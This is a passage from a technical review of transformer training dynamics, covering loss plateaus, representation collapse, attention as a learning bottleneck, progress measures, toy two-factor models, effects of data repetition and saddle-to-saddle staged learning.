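Gopalani and Hu looked for features that plateaus share across several algorithmic tasks. In their main task, the moving-window sum, the model receives 16 random numbers from 1 to 16 and must produce 16 outputs. The first output copies the first number. Each later output is the sum of the number at the same position and the one before it, minus 17 if the sum is 17 or more. For example, an input that begins 5, 9, 14 gives an output that begins 5, 14, 6. The transformer has one layer with one head, and it trains on fresh sequences at every step, so memorising examples doesn't help.

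The model soon gets the first output right but does badly on the other fifteen. Until it learns which two numbers to add, it can only guess among 17 almost equally likely values for each of those outputs, which gives a loss of about 2.83 nats per output. Models also learn the easy parts of other tasks first. When adding two four-digit numbers, a model first learns the leading digit of the answer, which can only be 0 or 1. When rearranging a sequence according to instructions, it first produces the right tokens in the wrong order.

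During the plateau, the model also repeats itself. The share of outputs that equal the next output is small at the start of training but rises to about 0.8 within 50 steps. Meanwhile, the hidden states, the vectors the network computes at each position, become nearly parallel. Their average cosine similarity, which would be 1 if they all pointed the same way and 0 if they were all at right angles, reaches about 0.95 between output positions, excluding the first. Gopalani and Hu call this representation collapse. It appears in the vectors after the attention layer but not in those before it.

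The repetition doesn't come from the data. In a running-total task where neighbouring answers always differ, the model still relies on a handful of tokens during the plateau, and the cosine similarity reaches 0.8. Conversely, when the right answer is the first input repeated 16 times, the loss has no noticeable plateau.

Gopalani and Hu leave open why training goes through this state. One plausible explanation is that a model has little basis for giving different answers at different positions until it learns which inputs matter for which output. Parallel vectors and repeated outputs would then result from the partial solution rather than keep the model stuck there. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026) gives some support for treating the collapse and the plateau as separate, although it doesn't study transformers. In one of its synthetic tasks, the loss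 stayed flat for about as long in networks under ordinary training, which didn't fully collapse, as in networks under an alternative method, which did.

The same signs appear early in the training of language models. Gopalani and Hu tested four models from Pythia, a family of open language models with many saved checkpoints. The models had 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, and each generated eight tokens in response to each of 100 school science questions. The average cosine similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers repeated a single token, such as a line break. For OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, and 0.43 at step 600.

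These results show that language models pass through a similar state very early in training. They don't show that this state delays the models' learning, or that the same thing happens before later jumps in ability.

### Attention as the bottleneck

In the moving-window sum, each output depends on only one or two inputs, so the right attention pattern is known. Gopalani and Hu define an attention progress measure as the share of attention that falls on the right positions:

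attention progress = (sum of |Aᵢⱼ| over the right pairs) / (sum of |Aᵢⱼ| over all pairs).

Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j. The formula uses absolute values because this transformer's simplified attention can produce negative weights. If a position gives weights of 0.5, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 to four earlier positions, and the first and third are the right ones, its share is 0.8 out of 1.0, or 80 per cent.

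Over training, the measure rises from near 0 to near 0.8. It climbs noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely falls and both repetition and collapse decline. Gopalani and Hu then changed attention directly to test whether it controls the length of the plateau.

- **Strengthening the right positions.** Multiplying attention at these positions by 10 from the start made the model converge sooner. The peak cosine similarity fell from about 0.95 to 0.6. Making the change partway through the plateau also helped.
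- **Weakening them.** Multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened the plateau, and the repetition and collapse lasted longer too.
- **Supplying the final attention.** The researchers fixed the attention weights and embeddings at the values from a finished model, then trained the other layers from scratch. The plateau essentially disappeared.
- **Supplying other parts.** Fixing the feed-forward layer at its final values left a long plateau. So did fixing the embeddings together with the output layer.

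The final embeddings didn't help without the final attention weights, so the attention weights must be the bottleneck. Baherwani and colleagues found the same bottleneck in another task, where the model predicts how a row of coloured cells changes under a rule that depends on each cell's neighbours. Longer rows normally mean much longer plateaus, but when the researchers boosted attention to the right neighbourhood, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps regardless of row length.

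The final attention weights are of little use until other parts of the network have also developed. In the matrix-completion task, Gopalani and colleagues put these weights into a model from the middle of the plateau, without further training, and the error on missing entries stayed at about 0.22. This may be because attention weights work together with positional embeddings, the vectors that mark each entry's position in the table. Positional embeddings take on their final arrangement only after the drop in loss, while the embeddings for the numbers settle before it.

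Baherwani and colleagues had more success when they copied attention patterns instead of the weights that produce them. They took the first Pythia checkpoint with a given ability and copied the patterns of up to 16 heads into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the ability. Pythia's checkpoints are mostly 1,000 training steps apart, so the rest of the earlier model was presumably almost ready to support the ability.

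Attention can't be the only cause of plateaus. Sahasrabudhe found the same plateau at ln K in recurrent and gated feed-forward networks, neither of which had attention. A purely linear network did not leave the plateau in 30,000 steps, because using the selector requires combining it non-linearly with the base string. In all these cases, the model must combine parts of its input before the loss can fall, and in a transformer, attention does much of the combining.

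### Slow drift or lucky guess?

The idea of hidden progress comes from work on a simpler problem. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained various small networks, including a simplified transformer, to predict whether k particular bits of a random string contain an odd or even number of ones. With 50 bits and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples. As in the parity task that Baherwani and colleagues used, knowing two of the three bits doesn't help predict the answer, so accuracy doesn't rise as the network gets closer to finding all three.

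Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the idea that the network moves at random until it happens on the right bits. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but in a million runs, none finished in much less than the typical time. Runs that started from the same weights took similar times even when they trained on different data. If the search were random, making the network much wider should act like running many searches at once, but beyond a certain width it brought no further speed-up.

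Their explanation is that, from the start, the gradient averaged over all inputs pushes slightly harder on the weights for the relevant bits than on the others. Each batch gives only a noisy estimate of this push, but the noise partly cancels over time. If the average push is β and the random error in each step has size σ, after t steps the push adds up to βt, while the error adds up to only about σ√t. If β is one hundredth of σ, the two totals are equal after 10,000 steps, and the total push is twice the total error after 40,000.

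The loss starts to fall visibly once the relevant weights are larger than all the irrelevant ones. Barak and colleagues prove that, for an idealised network with long inputs, the error stays at 49 per cent or more for nearly all of training. More recently, *Awakening of the Buddha* (2026) proves that networks can pick out the relevant input directions while the loss is still flat, although the theorem doesn't establish when the plateau ends.

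On the parity problem, the error of very wide networks with a particular type of unit, trained with large batches, fell from the beginning, with no plateau. So the plateau depends on the network and the training method as well as the task.

### Forecasting the jump

A progress measure would be most useful if it could predict a jump before anyone had seen the finished model. Most existing measures can't do this because calculating them requires already knowing part of the answer.

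In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. These models show grokking, in which accuracy on unseen examples jumps long after the model has fitted its training examples. The researchers analyzed a finished model and found that it represents numbers as angles on circles, using five main frequencies. They then calculated the loss at earlier checkpoints, first with only those frequencies present and then with only those removed. Both quantities changed steadily before the jump, but calculating them required first finding the five frequencies in the finished model.

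| Measure | What it tracks | What a researcher must know first |
|---|---|---|
| Attention progress | Share of attention on the right positions | The right positions |
| Loss with certain frequencies kept or removed | Growth of a known algorithm | How the finished network works |
| Selector shuffling | Effect of one part of the input on the loss | Which part of the input to test |
| Weight movement | Largest change in any weight since the start | Nothing about the answer |

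Selector shuffling is a reasonable middle case, since a researcher can suspect that part of the input matters without knowing how. But its timing gives only a rough forecast of the drop. Selector use became detectable after about 48 per cent of the wait, with a spread of 14 percentage points. If it appeared at step 1,000, we'd expect the drop between steps 1,600 and 2,900. One of Sahasrabudhe's examples falls outside that spread, with selector use appearing at about step 2,750, or 32 per cent of the way to the drop at about step 8,700.

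Weight movement is the most general measure in the table. In the parity task, Barak and colleagues found that it grows during the plateau and distinguishes real learning from training on random labels. It shows that the model is making progress but not which ability will result, and they didn't try to use it to predict when the jump would occur. They define a progress measure broadly, as any function of the training state that helps predict the time remaining. For a program that checks every possible answer in a fixed order, the number of answers checked so far would qualify.

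The loss curve can be used without knowing the solution, and it may contain some warning signs. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation Reveal About a Neural Network?* (2026) reports that recent fluctuations in the loss gave advance warning of every loss spike in a set of transformers learning modular addition. But spikes are sudden rises, so a method that predicts them may not predict the drop at the end of a plateau.

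People often have only the loss curve to help them decide whether to continue training. *How Far Back Should a Transformer Look?* (2026) describes ten runs of a model that predicts music. In six of them, the loss dropped after a long plateau, between epochs 41 and 172, and in the other four it hadn't dropped by epoch 200. Early stopping, a common rule that ends training when the loss on unseen data stops improving, would have ended two of the six successful runs too soon.

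The same uncertainty affects safety testing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, notes that changes inside a model need not coincide with changes in its behaviour. Testing a model's behaviour partway through training therefore gives limited assurance about the finished model. A progress measure would be useful here only if researchers could use it during a plateau to predict which runs will suddenly improve. So far, they have calculated these measures mostly for runs that eventually succeeded.

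## The sudden drop: attention and weights that speed each other up

Progress measures show that useful changes build up during a plateau, but they don't explain why the loss then falls so quickly. One explanation is that the network needs two things at once, and each is slow to learn without the other. The simplest model of this has only two weights and can be solved exactly. A slightly larger model includes attention and predicts how the length of the plateau depends on the data.

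### Two weights multiplied together

Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, u and v, and the right output is a target s. The loss is ½(s − uv)². Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at these rates:

du/dt = v(s − uv)

dv/dt = u(s − uv)

As in Nam and colleagues' model of skills, each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, so both start slowly if they are tiny. If both are exactly zero, the gradient is zero and they never move. This is a saddle point, where the loss would still fall if both weights grew together.

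Now let a = uv, and let the two weights start out equal. They then stay equal, so u² and v² both equal a, and the product rule gives

da/dt = (u² + v²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a).

While a is far below s, it grows exponentially, because its growth rate is proportional to its own size. Near the target, the factor s − a brings the growth to a stop. The result is an S-shaped curve. If a starts at a₀, it reaches half of its target at time

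(1/2s) × ln((s − a₀)/a₀).

With s = 1 and a₀ = 0.0001, that takes about 4.6 time units. Halfway through that time, a has grown a hundredfold, to 0.01, but the loss has fallen by only 2 per cent. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent of the target takes 2.2 units.

A smaller starting value lengthens the wait but not the rise. With a₀ = 0.00000001, the wait doubles to 9.2 units, while the rise still takes 2.2. The speed depends only on the current value of a, so every run climbs from 10 to 90 per cent in the same way.

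The multiplication causes the plateau. A single weight w with the same target would follow dw/dt = s − w. Starting from zero, it would change fastest at the start and get halfway in 0.69 units of time, with no plateau. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived the two-factor equations for deep linear networks. Their formula also gives larger targets a shorter plateau, so a network with several products to learn tends to learn those with larger targets first.

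### One relevant token among many

In a transformer, the two factors can be attention and the weights that process what attention retrieves. Zucchet and colleagues study this case with a task called single-location regression. Each input is a sequence of T random d-dimensional vectors, and the right answer is the last vector multiplied by a fixed matrix W*. The model therefore has to learn both to attend to the last position and to multiply the vector there by W*.

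Their toy model takes a weighted average of the T vectors and multiplies it by a learned matrix W. Each position has one adjustable score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1. W and all the scores start at zero. For long sequences and large d, and with gradient flow on the average loss, two numbers describe the whole state of training. One is w, which measures how far W has grown in the direction of W*. The other is the lead g of the last position's score over the others. Attention to the last position is then

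α = 1/(1 + (T − 1)e^(−g)),

which starts at 1/T. The two numbers change as follows:

dw/dt = α(√d − αw)/d − (1 − α)²w/(d(T − 1))

dg/dt = α(1 − α) × [w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w²/(d(T − 1))]

In both equations, the term with √d comes from the relevant vector, and the other comes from the noise that the irrelevant vectors add.

At the start, w is zero, so the model's output is zero wherever it attends. Changing the attention therefore can't affect the loss, and dg/dt is zero too. By contrast, w does receive a signal, but it is weak because the relevant vector makes up only 1/T of the average. With T = 512 and d = 64, w has to reach 8 but initially grows by only 1/4,096 per unit of time.

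Once w is above zero, attending to the last position brings the output closer to the answer, so attention begins to rise. As attention rises and W improves, each gives the other a stronger signal. The loss falls sharply when this feedback becomes strong.

Until then, increasing W amplifies the irrelevant vectors along with the relevant one, so under uniform attention even the best W lowers the loss by only a fraction 1/T, or 0.2 per cent for 512 vectors.

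After the drop, w overshoots its final value and then comes back down. When half of the attention is on the right vector, the best w is about twice its final value, which makes up for the diluted input. In the last part of training, the main change is that attention rises slowly towards 1, because the softmax output changes less and less as the lead grows.

### Testing which part learns first

According to these equations, attention can't start learning until W has started. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, tested this order by training the two parts separately. In their main task, a one-head transformer must decide whether a string contains a particular symbol, which it has to discover from labelled examples. When they trained both parts together on an alphabet of 50 symbols, the output layer first began to favour the right symbol.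 Attention then started to move noticeably around step 31 and had nearly settled by step 127.

The reverse order provably fails. If attention starts out uniform, receives one update, and then stays fixed while the output layer trains, the error for at least one target symbol stays above a fixed level, however long the output layer trains. Updating the output layer once, then making one large update to attention, and then training the output layer further provably works for every symbol.

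Single-location regression gave the same result in the paper's experiments. The attention-first schedule ended with a test loss of 0.43, not much better than the 0.50 from training attention alone. The output–attention–output schedule reached 0.01, the same as joint training.

That schedule matched joint training on five of six tasks. On the sixth, which required a string to contain both of two symbols, it reached 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 99 for joint training and 94 for training attention alone. The model for this task had four heads with random output weights. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that some heads happened to favour one of the symbols, so attention had a useful signal from the start. This is compatible with the toy equations, since attention only needs w to be above zero, and it suggests that the order matters less in models with many heads.

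### What sets the length of the plateau

Near the start of training, the two equations for the toy model become much simpler. With λ = 1/(T√d), they are approximately

dw/dt = λ(1 + g) and dg/dt = λw.

The solution is w = sinh(λt) and g = cosh(λt) − 1. Early on, w grows in proportion to time and g in proportion to time squared, so attention lags. When w has reached 0.1, g is only 0.005. From this solution, Zucchet and colleagues estimate how long the loss takes to fall by a fraction ε:

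escape time ≈ (T√d/2) × ln(2εT√d).

The formula contains T√d, not √(dT), as λ in the simplified equations shows. Apart from the logarithm, the wait doubles when the sequence length doubles or the dimension quadruples.

For T = 512 and d = 64, the formula predicts that the loss falls by 80 per cent after about 18,000 time units. That is far too long, because the simplified equations leave out the exponential in the softmax. While attention is still small, α is close to e^g/T, which gives dw/dt = λe^g and dg/dt = λwe^g. Dividing one by the other gives dg/dw = w, so g = w²/2. The total wait is the integral of e^(−w²/2) from zero to infinity, divided by λ, which is about 1.25 × T√d. This estimate no longer contains a logarithm, and it gives about 5,100 time units for the same example.

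Simulations of the toy model agree with this shorter estimate. The power law that Zucchet and colleagues fitted to the results, 1.51 × T^0.99 × d^0.49, gives about 5,600.

They then trained ordinary transformers on a harder version of the task, in which the relevant vector appeared at a random position and an extra number in each vector marked whether it was the relevant one. Most of these models used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. For comparison, they trained a small transformer with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one step size for all weights.

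| Model | Fitted plateau length | Effect of doubling T | Effect of doubling d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, gradient flow | 1.51 × T^0.99 × d^0.49 | 2.0 times as long | 1.4 times as long |
| Two layers, four heads, Adam | 0.76 × T^0.80 × d^1.29 | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| One layer, one head, Adam | 1.45 × T^0.57 × d^1.31 | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| One layer, one head, SGD | 6.42 × T^1.07 × d^1.44 | 2.1 times | 2.7 times |

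Longer sequences and larger dimensions delay the drop in every case, as the theory predicts, but the exponents differ a lot. Dimension matters much more in the transformers than in the toy model. Changing only the optimiser nearly halves the exponent for sequence length, and on the hardest versions of the task SGD was almost a hundred times slower than Adam. When the relevant vector was always at the same position, the exponent for length fell to about 0.3. So the theory is a good guide to which changes lengthen a plateau, but its exponents don't carry over to a new architecture or optimiser.

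### Two kinds of repetition

In-context repetition and cross-sample repetition both shorten the plateau, for different reasons. Zucchet and colleagues illustrate them with the name "Harry Potter", which appears many times in the same context within a Harry Potter chapter (in-context repetition) and more often than "Sirius Black" across the whole series (cross-sample repetition).

Placing the relevant vector at B positions in each sequence models in-context repetition. Together, the copies start with B/T of the attention instead of 1/T, so the task behaves like one with a shorter sequence. Doubling B cuts the wait before the loss drops by half in the toy model and by about 43 per cent in the two-layer transformer.

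To model cross-sample repetition, they replaced the relevant vector with one particular vector, the same throughout training, in a share p of the sequences. This doesn't change the initial attention. But W quickly learns what to do with the repeated vector, which is enough to give attention a signal. Attention then rises, and W learns the rest of the mapping faster as a result. The predicted plateau length is proportional to

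T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²).

With d = 64 and p = 0.2, the plateau is 44 per cent shorter than without repetition. If p is 1, the formula no longer depends on d, because W has only one vector to learn. The toy model escapes the plateau sooner even when tested on data without repetition. Transformers showed the same trend, but no power law fitted their results well.

The benefit of repetition is temporary. Even in the toy model, it slows the final part of learning, since fewer examples cover the rest of the mapping. Larger models can also overfit, learning rules that work on the repeated data but not on new data. For language models, *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) cites evidence that up to about four passes through a dataset are as good as new data, with diminishing returns after that. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), repeated documents made up only about a tenth of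 the training tokens but raised the loss on new text, and the increase was largest at a particular size of the repeated set.

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, offer another reason why repetition can speed up learning. They trained small feed-forward networks on a parity problem in which six of the 20 input bits were relevant. A network that used the same 16,384 examples at every step needed 1,500 steps, while one that used all 1,048,576 possible inputs needed more than 2,000.

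The proposed explanation is that chance imbalances in a small sample make the second layer grow quickly, and a larger second layer makes the first learn faster. Even training on random labels first helped the networks learn the real task faster, and the same method also sped up a transformer learning modular addition.

The two explanations differ because the repeated vector in single-location regression teaches W part of the right answer, while a random label can't teach the model anything about the task. But both involve a product in which enlarging one factor speeds up the other. In transformers, Liu and colleagues narrowed the gap between small and large datasets by giving the weights that compute attention scores a higher learning rate or a larger initial scale. They don't expect to see the effect directly in most ordinary text, which already contains many near-duplicates and has less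 clear structure.

### Recalling a pair from the context

Single-location regression requires sparse attention by design, so Zucchet and colleagues also tested a less artificial task, associative recall. The input lists pairs of tokens followed by a query token, and the model must give the query's partner. If the pairs are YI, AX, UR, ZY and CA and the query is Z, the answer is Y. The pairings change with every sequence, so memorising them doesn't help. Transformers typically solve the task with an induction head, which needs sparse attention patterns in two layers.

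Their four-layer transformers stayed near zero accuracy for a long time and then improved sharply. There was only one rise, although the solution needs two attention patterns. Both patterns formed at the same time, one in the third layer and the other in the fourth. The time to reach 5 per cent accuracy fitted

0.55 × (vocabulary size)^0.79 × (number of pairs)^2.25.

Doubling the vocabulary made the wait 1.7 times as long, while doubling the number of pairs made it 4.8 times as long. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the number of pairs has such a large effect because each attention pattern is hard to find in a long list and also depends on the other, but they haven't tested this.

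The 5 per cent threshold might also make the wait appear to grow more steeply with the number of pairs. A model that picks a random partner from the list scores about 3 per cent with 32 pairs but about 6 per cent with 16. With short lists, a model could therefore pass the threshold once it has learned to choose a partner from the list, before it can match the query.

Repetition helped here too. Repeating the query's pair within the list made the ability appear in about a quarter of the time. Drawing the query more often from two favoured tokens made it appear in about half the time. Both figures come from test data without repetition.

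Too much repetition encouraged a shortcut. If the query's pair appears several times in a list, a model can answer correctly by choosing the most frequent partner, without using the query. The shortcut fails when every pair appears once. Models trained with heavy repetition did poorly on such lists, and in some cases their test accuracy began to improve only late in training.

### Softmax, depth and ordinary text

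Sparse attention is essential in the toy model, but a transformer can sometimes reach a low loss without it. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2026) analyses a one-layer model trained with cross-entropy, in which the attention scores depend on the tokens. Until nearly all attention is on the relevant tokens, the scale of the output weights grows like ln t and the scale of the attention scores grows like r(ln t)², where r is the learning rate of the attention weights divided by that of the output weights. With r = 100, almost all attention ended up on the relevant tokens. With r = 0.01, attention stayed close to uniform, but the loss went to zero anyway.

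The difference arises because the irrelevant tokens in their task point in directions that the output layer can ignore, so larger output weights can make up for a diluted signal. In single-location regression, the irrelevant vectors look just like the relevant one, and only attention can remove them. We should therefore expect the feedback to produce sparse attention mainly when the output layer can't filter out the noise.

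*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives a similar loop for cross-entropy, so the feedback doesn't depend on the toy model's squared-error loss. In this loop, a position that helps a prediction receives more attention, and the vector read from that position then adapts to the prediction. But the form of attention can change the transition. In *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), softmax attention jumps directly from uniform attention to copying as the number of training sequences grows, while linear attention, which omits the softmax, passes through an intermediate phase.

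A real transformer also multiplies more parameters together than the toy model does, because it computes each attention score from two weight matrices, called query and key, instead of adjusting the score directly. Vashisht and Ramaswamy show that, when the two matrices start out balanced, their product learns at a rate that increases with its own size. The query and key matrices can therefore learn slowly at first, even without interacting with the output weights or other layers.

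The sparsest pattern is also not always the hardest to learn. In the parity task that Baherwani and colleagues used, models with 16 input bits had the most trouble when each output depended on about half of them. This is probably because there are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits out of 16, but only 16 ways to choose one and one way to choose all of them. The toy model doesn't have this difficulty because its attention can improve gradually as it shifts towards a single position.

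The toy equations also leave out chance, predicting a single waiting time for a given T and d. Baherwani and colleagues examined ten training runs for each of five sizes of the Pythia language model. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared at very different times in runs of the same size, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. Differences in the starting weights may not explain such a wide spread, since making the starting product a hundred times smaller in the two-weight model adds only 2.3 time units to the wait.

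Ordinary text also has no single relevant position or fixed dimension from which to calculate the wait before the drop, and it requires many attention patterns. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) studies a task in which several groups of earlier positions matter to different degrees. The transformers learned a sparse attention pattern for one group at a time, starting with the most important group.

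## The order of the stages: strong signals first

The feedback between two growing weights explains a single sudden drop in the loss. A task with several things to learn can produce several drops, often in a predictable order. In the simplest models, each part of the task is learned after a delay, which is shortest for the parts that matter most to the loss. Researchers have extended this result to simplified transformers, though it depends on the starting weights and the optimiser.

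### Two signals of different strength

Suppose a network has to learn two products of weights, with targets of 1 and 0.25. Each follows the equation for a single product, da/dt = 2a(s − a), with its own target s. If both start at 0.0001, the stronger signal gets halfway to its target after about 4.6 time units and the weaker one after about 15.6. The weaker one takes longer because its early growth rate, 2s, is a quarter of the stronger one's.

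The loss is ½(1 − a₁)² + ½(0.25 − a₂)², which starts at about 0.53. The network learns most of the stronger signal between times 3.5 and 5.7, and the loss then flattens near 0.031, the value for a network that has learned only that signal. By time 5.7, the second product, a₂, has grown about 17-fold, but it is still below 1 per cent of its target. It doesn't reach 10 per cent until about time 11.3.

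During this plateau, the weights are close to a saddle point where the first pair has reached its target and the second pair is still close to zero. In this pattern, called saddle-to-saddle dynamics, the weights approach a saddle, stay near it for a while, leave along the direction that grows fastest, and approach the next one. The example has four kinds of points with zero gradient, where the network has learned neither signal, only the strong one, only the weak one, or both. Training passes near all of these except the one with only the weak signal.

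The order also depends on the starting weights, but the weaker product would have to start about 230 times larger than the stronger one for both to get halfway at the same time. Smaller starting weights make the stages more distinct. If both products start at 0.00000001, the gap between their halfway points grows from 11 time units to 25. If they start at 0.01, the two rises overlap and the loss never flattens out between them.

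### Linear networks and rising rank

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row, with no non-linear steps between them. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli showed that, with suitable starting weights, its training splits into separate products like the two above. The split comes from the singular value decomposition, which writes the correlations between inputs and outputs as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern links one direction in the input to one direction in the output, and its singular value plays the role of s. Broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, affect many features of many items, so they have the largest singular values and these networks learn them first.

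The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns in it. In a linear network whose singular values are well separated, the rank of the overall input–output matrix rises by about one with each drop in the loss.

Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn through Gradual Rank Increase*, found a version of this in transformers. They proved that the difference between the current and starting weights grows in rank step by step when the weight matrices are diagonal and start out very small. Their experiments suggested that the same growth can occur without these restrictions.

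The known result is weaker for deep networks with ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies how these networks leave the saddle at zero. It shows that, along the best escape direction, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, so the guaranteed ratio in layer 16 is only two.

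### Linear attention: one drop or several

*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which each input sequence lists pairs of a vector x and a number y. Each y is a weighted sum of the entries of x, with weights that stay the same within a sequence but change between sequences. The model must predict y for a new x, so it has to do linear regression from the examples in the sequence. Its attention omits the softmax, which makes the training equations tractable.

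Many theoretical papers merge the query and key matrices into one, while ordinary transformers keep them separate. With enough heads, both versions can compute the same things in this task, but they learn differently.

With a merged matrix, the loss has one plateau and one drop. A single merged head can represent the whole solution, and the only points with zero gradient are the saddle at zero and the full solution, so there is no partial solution where training can pause.

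With separate matrices of rank one, each head can handle only one direction of the input. If x has D dimensions, there are 2^D kinds of solutions with zero gradient, one for each set of directions the model could have learned. Training that starts from small weights visits only D + 1 of them, adding one direction at a time, beginning with the one along which x varies most.

The theory also predicts the plateau heights. When the list of examples is very long, the loss at each plateau equals the total variance along the directions the model has not yet learned. In one experiment, four directions had variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each input had 31 example pairs. The predicted losses matched the simulated plateaus well.

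| Directions learned | Loss with a very long list | Loss with 31 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.14 |

At each plateau, the model performs principal component regression, a statistical method that uses only the directions with the most variance. The time needed to learn a direction is inversely proportional to the square of its variance, so from the same small start, the weakest of the four directions takes 16 times as long to learn as the strongest.

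Heads in real transformers usually have a rank between these two extremes. With eight directions, Zhang and colleagues found plateaus at eight levels for rank-one heads, at four clear levels for rank-two heads and at two levels for rank-four heads. All the query–key pairs in a head share one value weight, which scales the head's output. Once this weight has grown, the head learns its remaining pairs quickly. The number of stages therefore depends on the rank of the heads as well as on the task.

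With the softmax added back, the loss still fell in one drop for merged matrices and several for separate ones. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* likewise traces staged learning to the covariance of the input data, which sets a different timescale for each part of the solution.

### Equal signals can still come one at a time

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives a more general account that covers several architectures by treating neurons, convolutional filters and attention heads as "units". Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. In many architectures, a unit whose weights are all zero also stays at zero. In either case, the network behaves as if it had fewer units than it does.

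The saddles come from the solutions of smaller networks. For example, the best solution for a network with one unit is also a point with zero gradient in a network with a hundred, and under mild conditions it is a saddle there. Each stage then brings one or a few more units into use. The theorems about these points also apply to deep networks, but the analysis of how training moves between them covers only two-layer networks and is partly heuristic.

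The analysis identifies two separate reasons why the units or directions don't all grow together. In linear networks, the cause is the data, because stronger signals grow at a faster exponential rate. In linear attention, differences between the heads' starting weights are enough. A head's output is the product of value, key and query weights, so each weight grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. In the simplest case this gives dv/dt = v², which has the solution

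v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t).

If one head starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still at about 0.08. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the second would be at 0.9 when the first reached 1.

Zhang and colleagues tested the difference by making three signals equally strong. The linear network learned all of them in one drop, while linear attention still had separate plateaus. Adding units barely changed the linear network's curves but shortened the plateaus in linear attention, because the starting values of many heads lie closer together. So the order of the stages can reflect signal strength, but the existence of stages doesn't show that the signals differ in strength.

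### Heads that compete and then divide the work

Yüksel and colleagues provide the most detailed example with ordinary softmax attention. In their task, the next token depends on the previous 12, which form three groups of four. The average of each group passes through a fixed matrix, and the sum of the three results determines the probability of each of the 50 possible tokens. The groups differ in strength because each group's matrix is 1.7 times as large as the next one's. A transformer with one block and three heads can solve the task by giving each group its own head.

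At step 60 of training, all three heads attended mainly to the strongest group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group while the other two stayed on the strongest. By step 1,000, each head attended to its own group. Yüksel and colleagues call the first phase competitive and the later one cooperative.

They also checked the model's predicted probabilities, since attention patterns alone don't show what it has learned. They compared these with three rules, which use the strongest group, the two strongest groups and all three groups. The model's predictions moved close to each partial rule in turn and then away from it. They found the same sequence when they compared the model with transformers that could read only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens.

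In this set-up, the strongest group is also the nearest, so the model could have been learning either the strongest group or the most recent tokens first. When the researchers made the farthest group the strongest, the model still learned the groups in order of importance, and the stages were easier to see.

A simplified version of the task shows why the heads start by attending to the same position. If attention starts uniform and the value weights start at zero, attention to a position first grows with the square of its signal strength. For these strengths, the squares are about 8.4, 2.9 and 1. This growth is nearly the same in every head, so they all come to attend to the strongest signal. Once they have fitted it, the model can improve further only if one head shifts its attention to another position.

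The departing head begins to learn the matrix for the second signal while still attending mostly to the first position, which adds an unwanted term to the output. The other heads learn a negative copy of this term and cancel it. The cancellation fades as the departing head finishes its move to the second signal. This cancellation appears both in simulations of the simplified equations and in a small transformer trained on the original task. That agreement supports the theory more strongly than a match between loss curves would.

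Changes to the task or the starting weights altered the number of stages:

- **Equal strengths.** The model learned one group first, apparently by chance, and then the other two at the same time. Three stages became two.
- **Smaller differences in strength.** With a ratio of 1.3 instead of 1.7, there were still three stages, but they blurred into one another.
- **Identical heads.** When all heads started with exactly the same attention weights, the model learned the strongest group and never progressed further. Identical heads receive identical gradients, so none of them can leave.
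- **Less data.** The default training set had 9,000 sequences. As the researchers reduced it below certain sizes, the model completed fewer stages. With 600 sequences, it attended mainly to the two strongest groups even after it had begun to overfit.

A small dataset can end the stages early, so that the model never learns the weakest pattern, however long it trains. But limited data doesn't cause the stages, because they also appeared when the researchers drew fresh sequences at every step.

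The order was less clear when the groups overlapped, because a position could then belong to two signals. In that case, models with three and four heads learned the positions in different orders.

The proofs apply to a regression version of the task with one position per group, independent input vectors, orthogonal matrices of unequal strength, unlimited data, and attention that depends only on position. For this version, Yüksel and colleagues prove that heads that start out identical, and favour no other signal over the strongest, all converge on the strongest. With h heads, each ends up carrying 1/h of that signal. Heads that start within a small distance ε of one another follow the same path for a time proportional to ln(1/ε).

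A further theorem proves that the departing head learns the second signal, assuming that the other heads adjust instantly and that the departing head never returns to the first position. The same argument extends to later heads. These theorems cover the phases separately, so they don't prove the result for a complete training run. Simulations support the links between phases.

### Focus, dilution and common tokens

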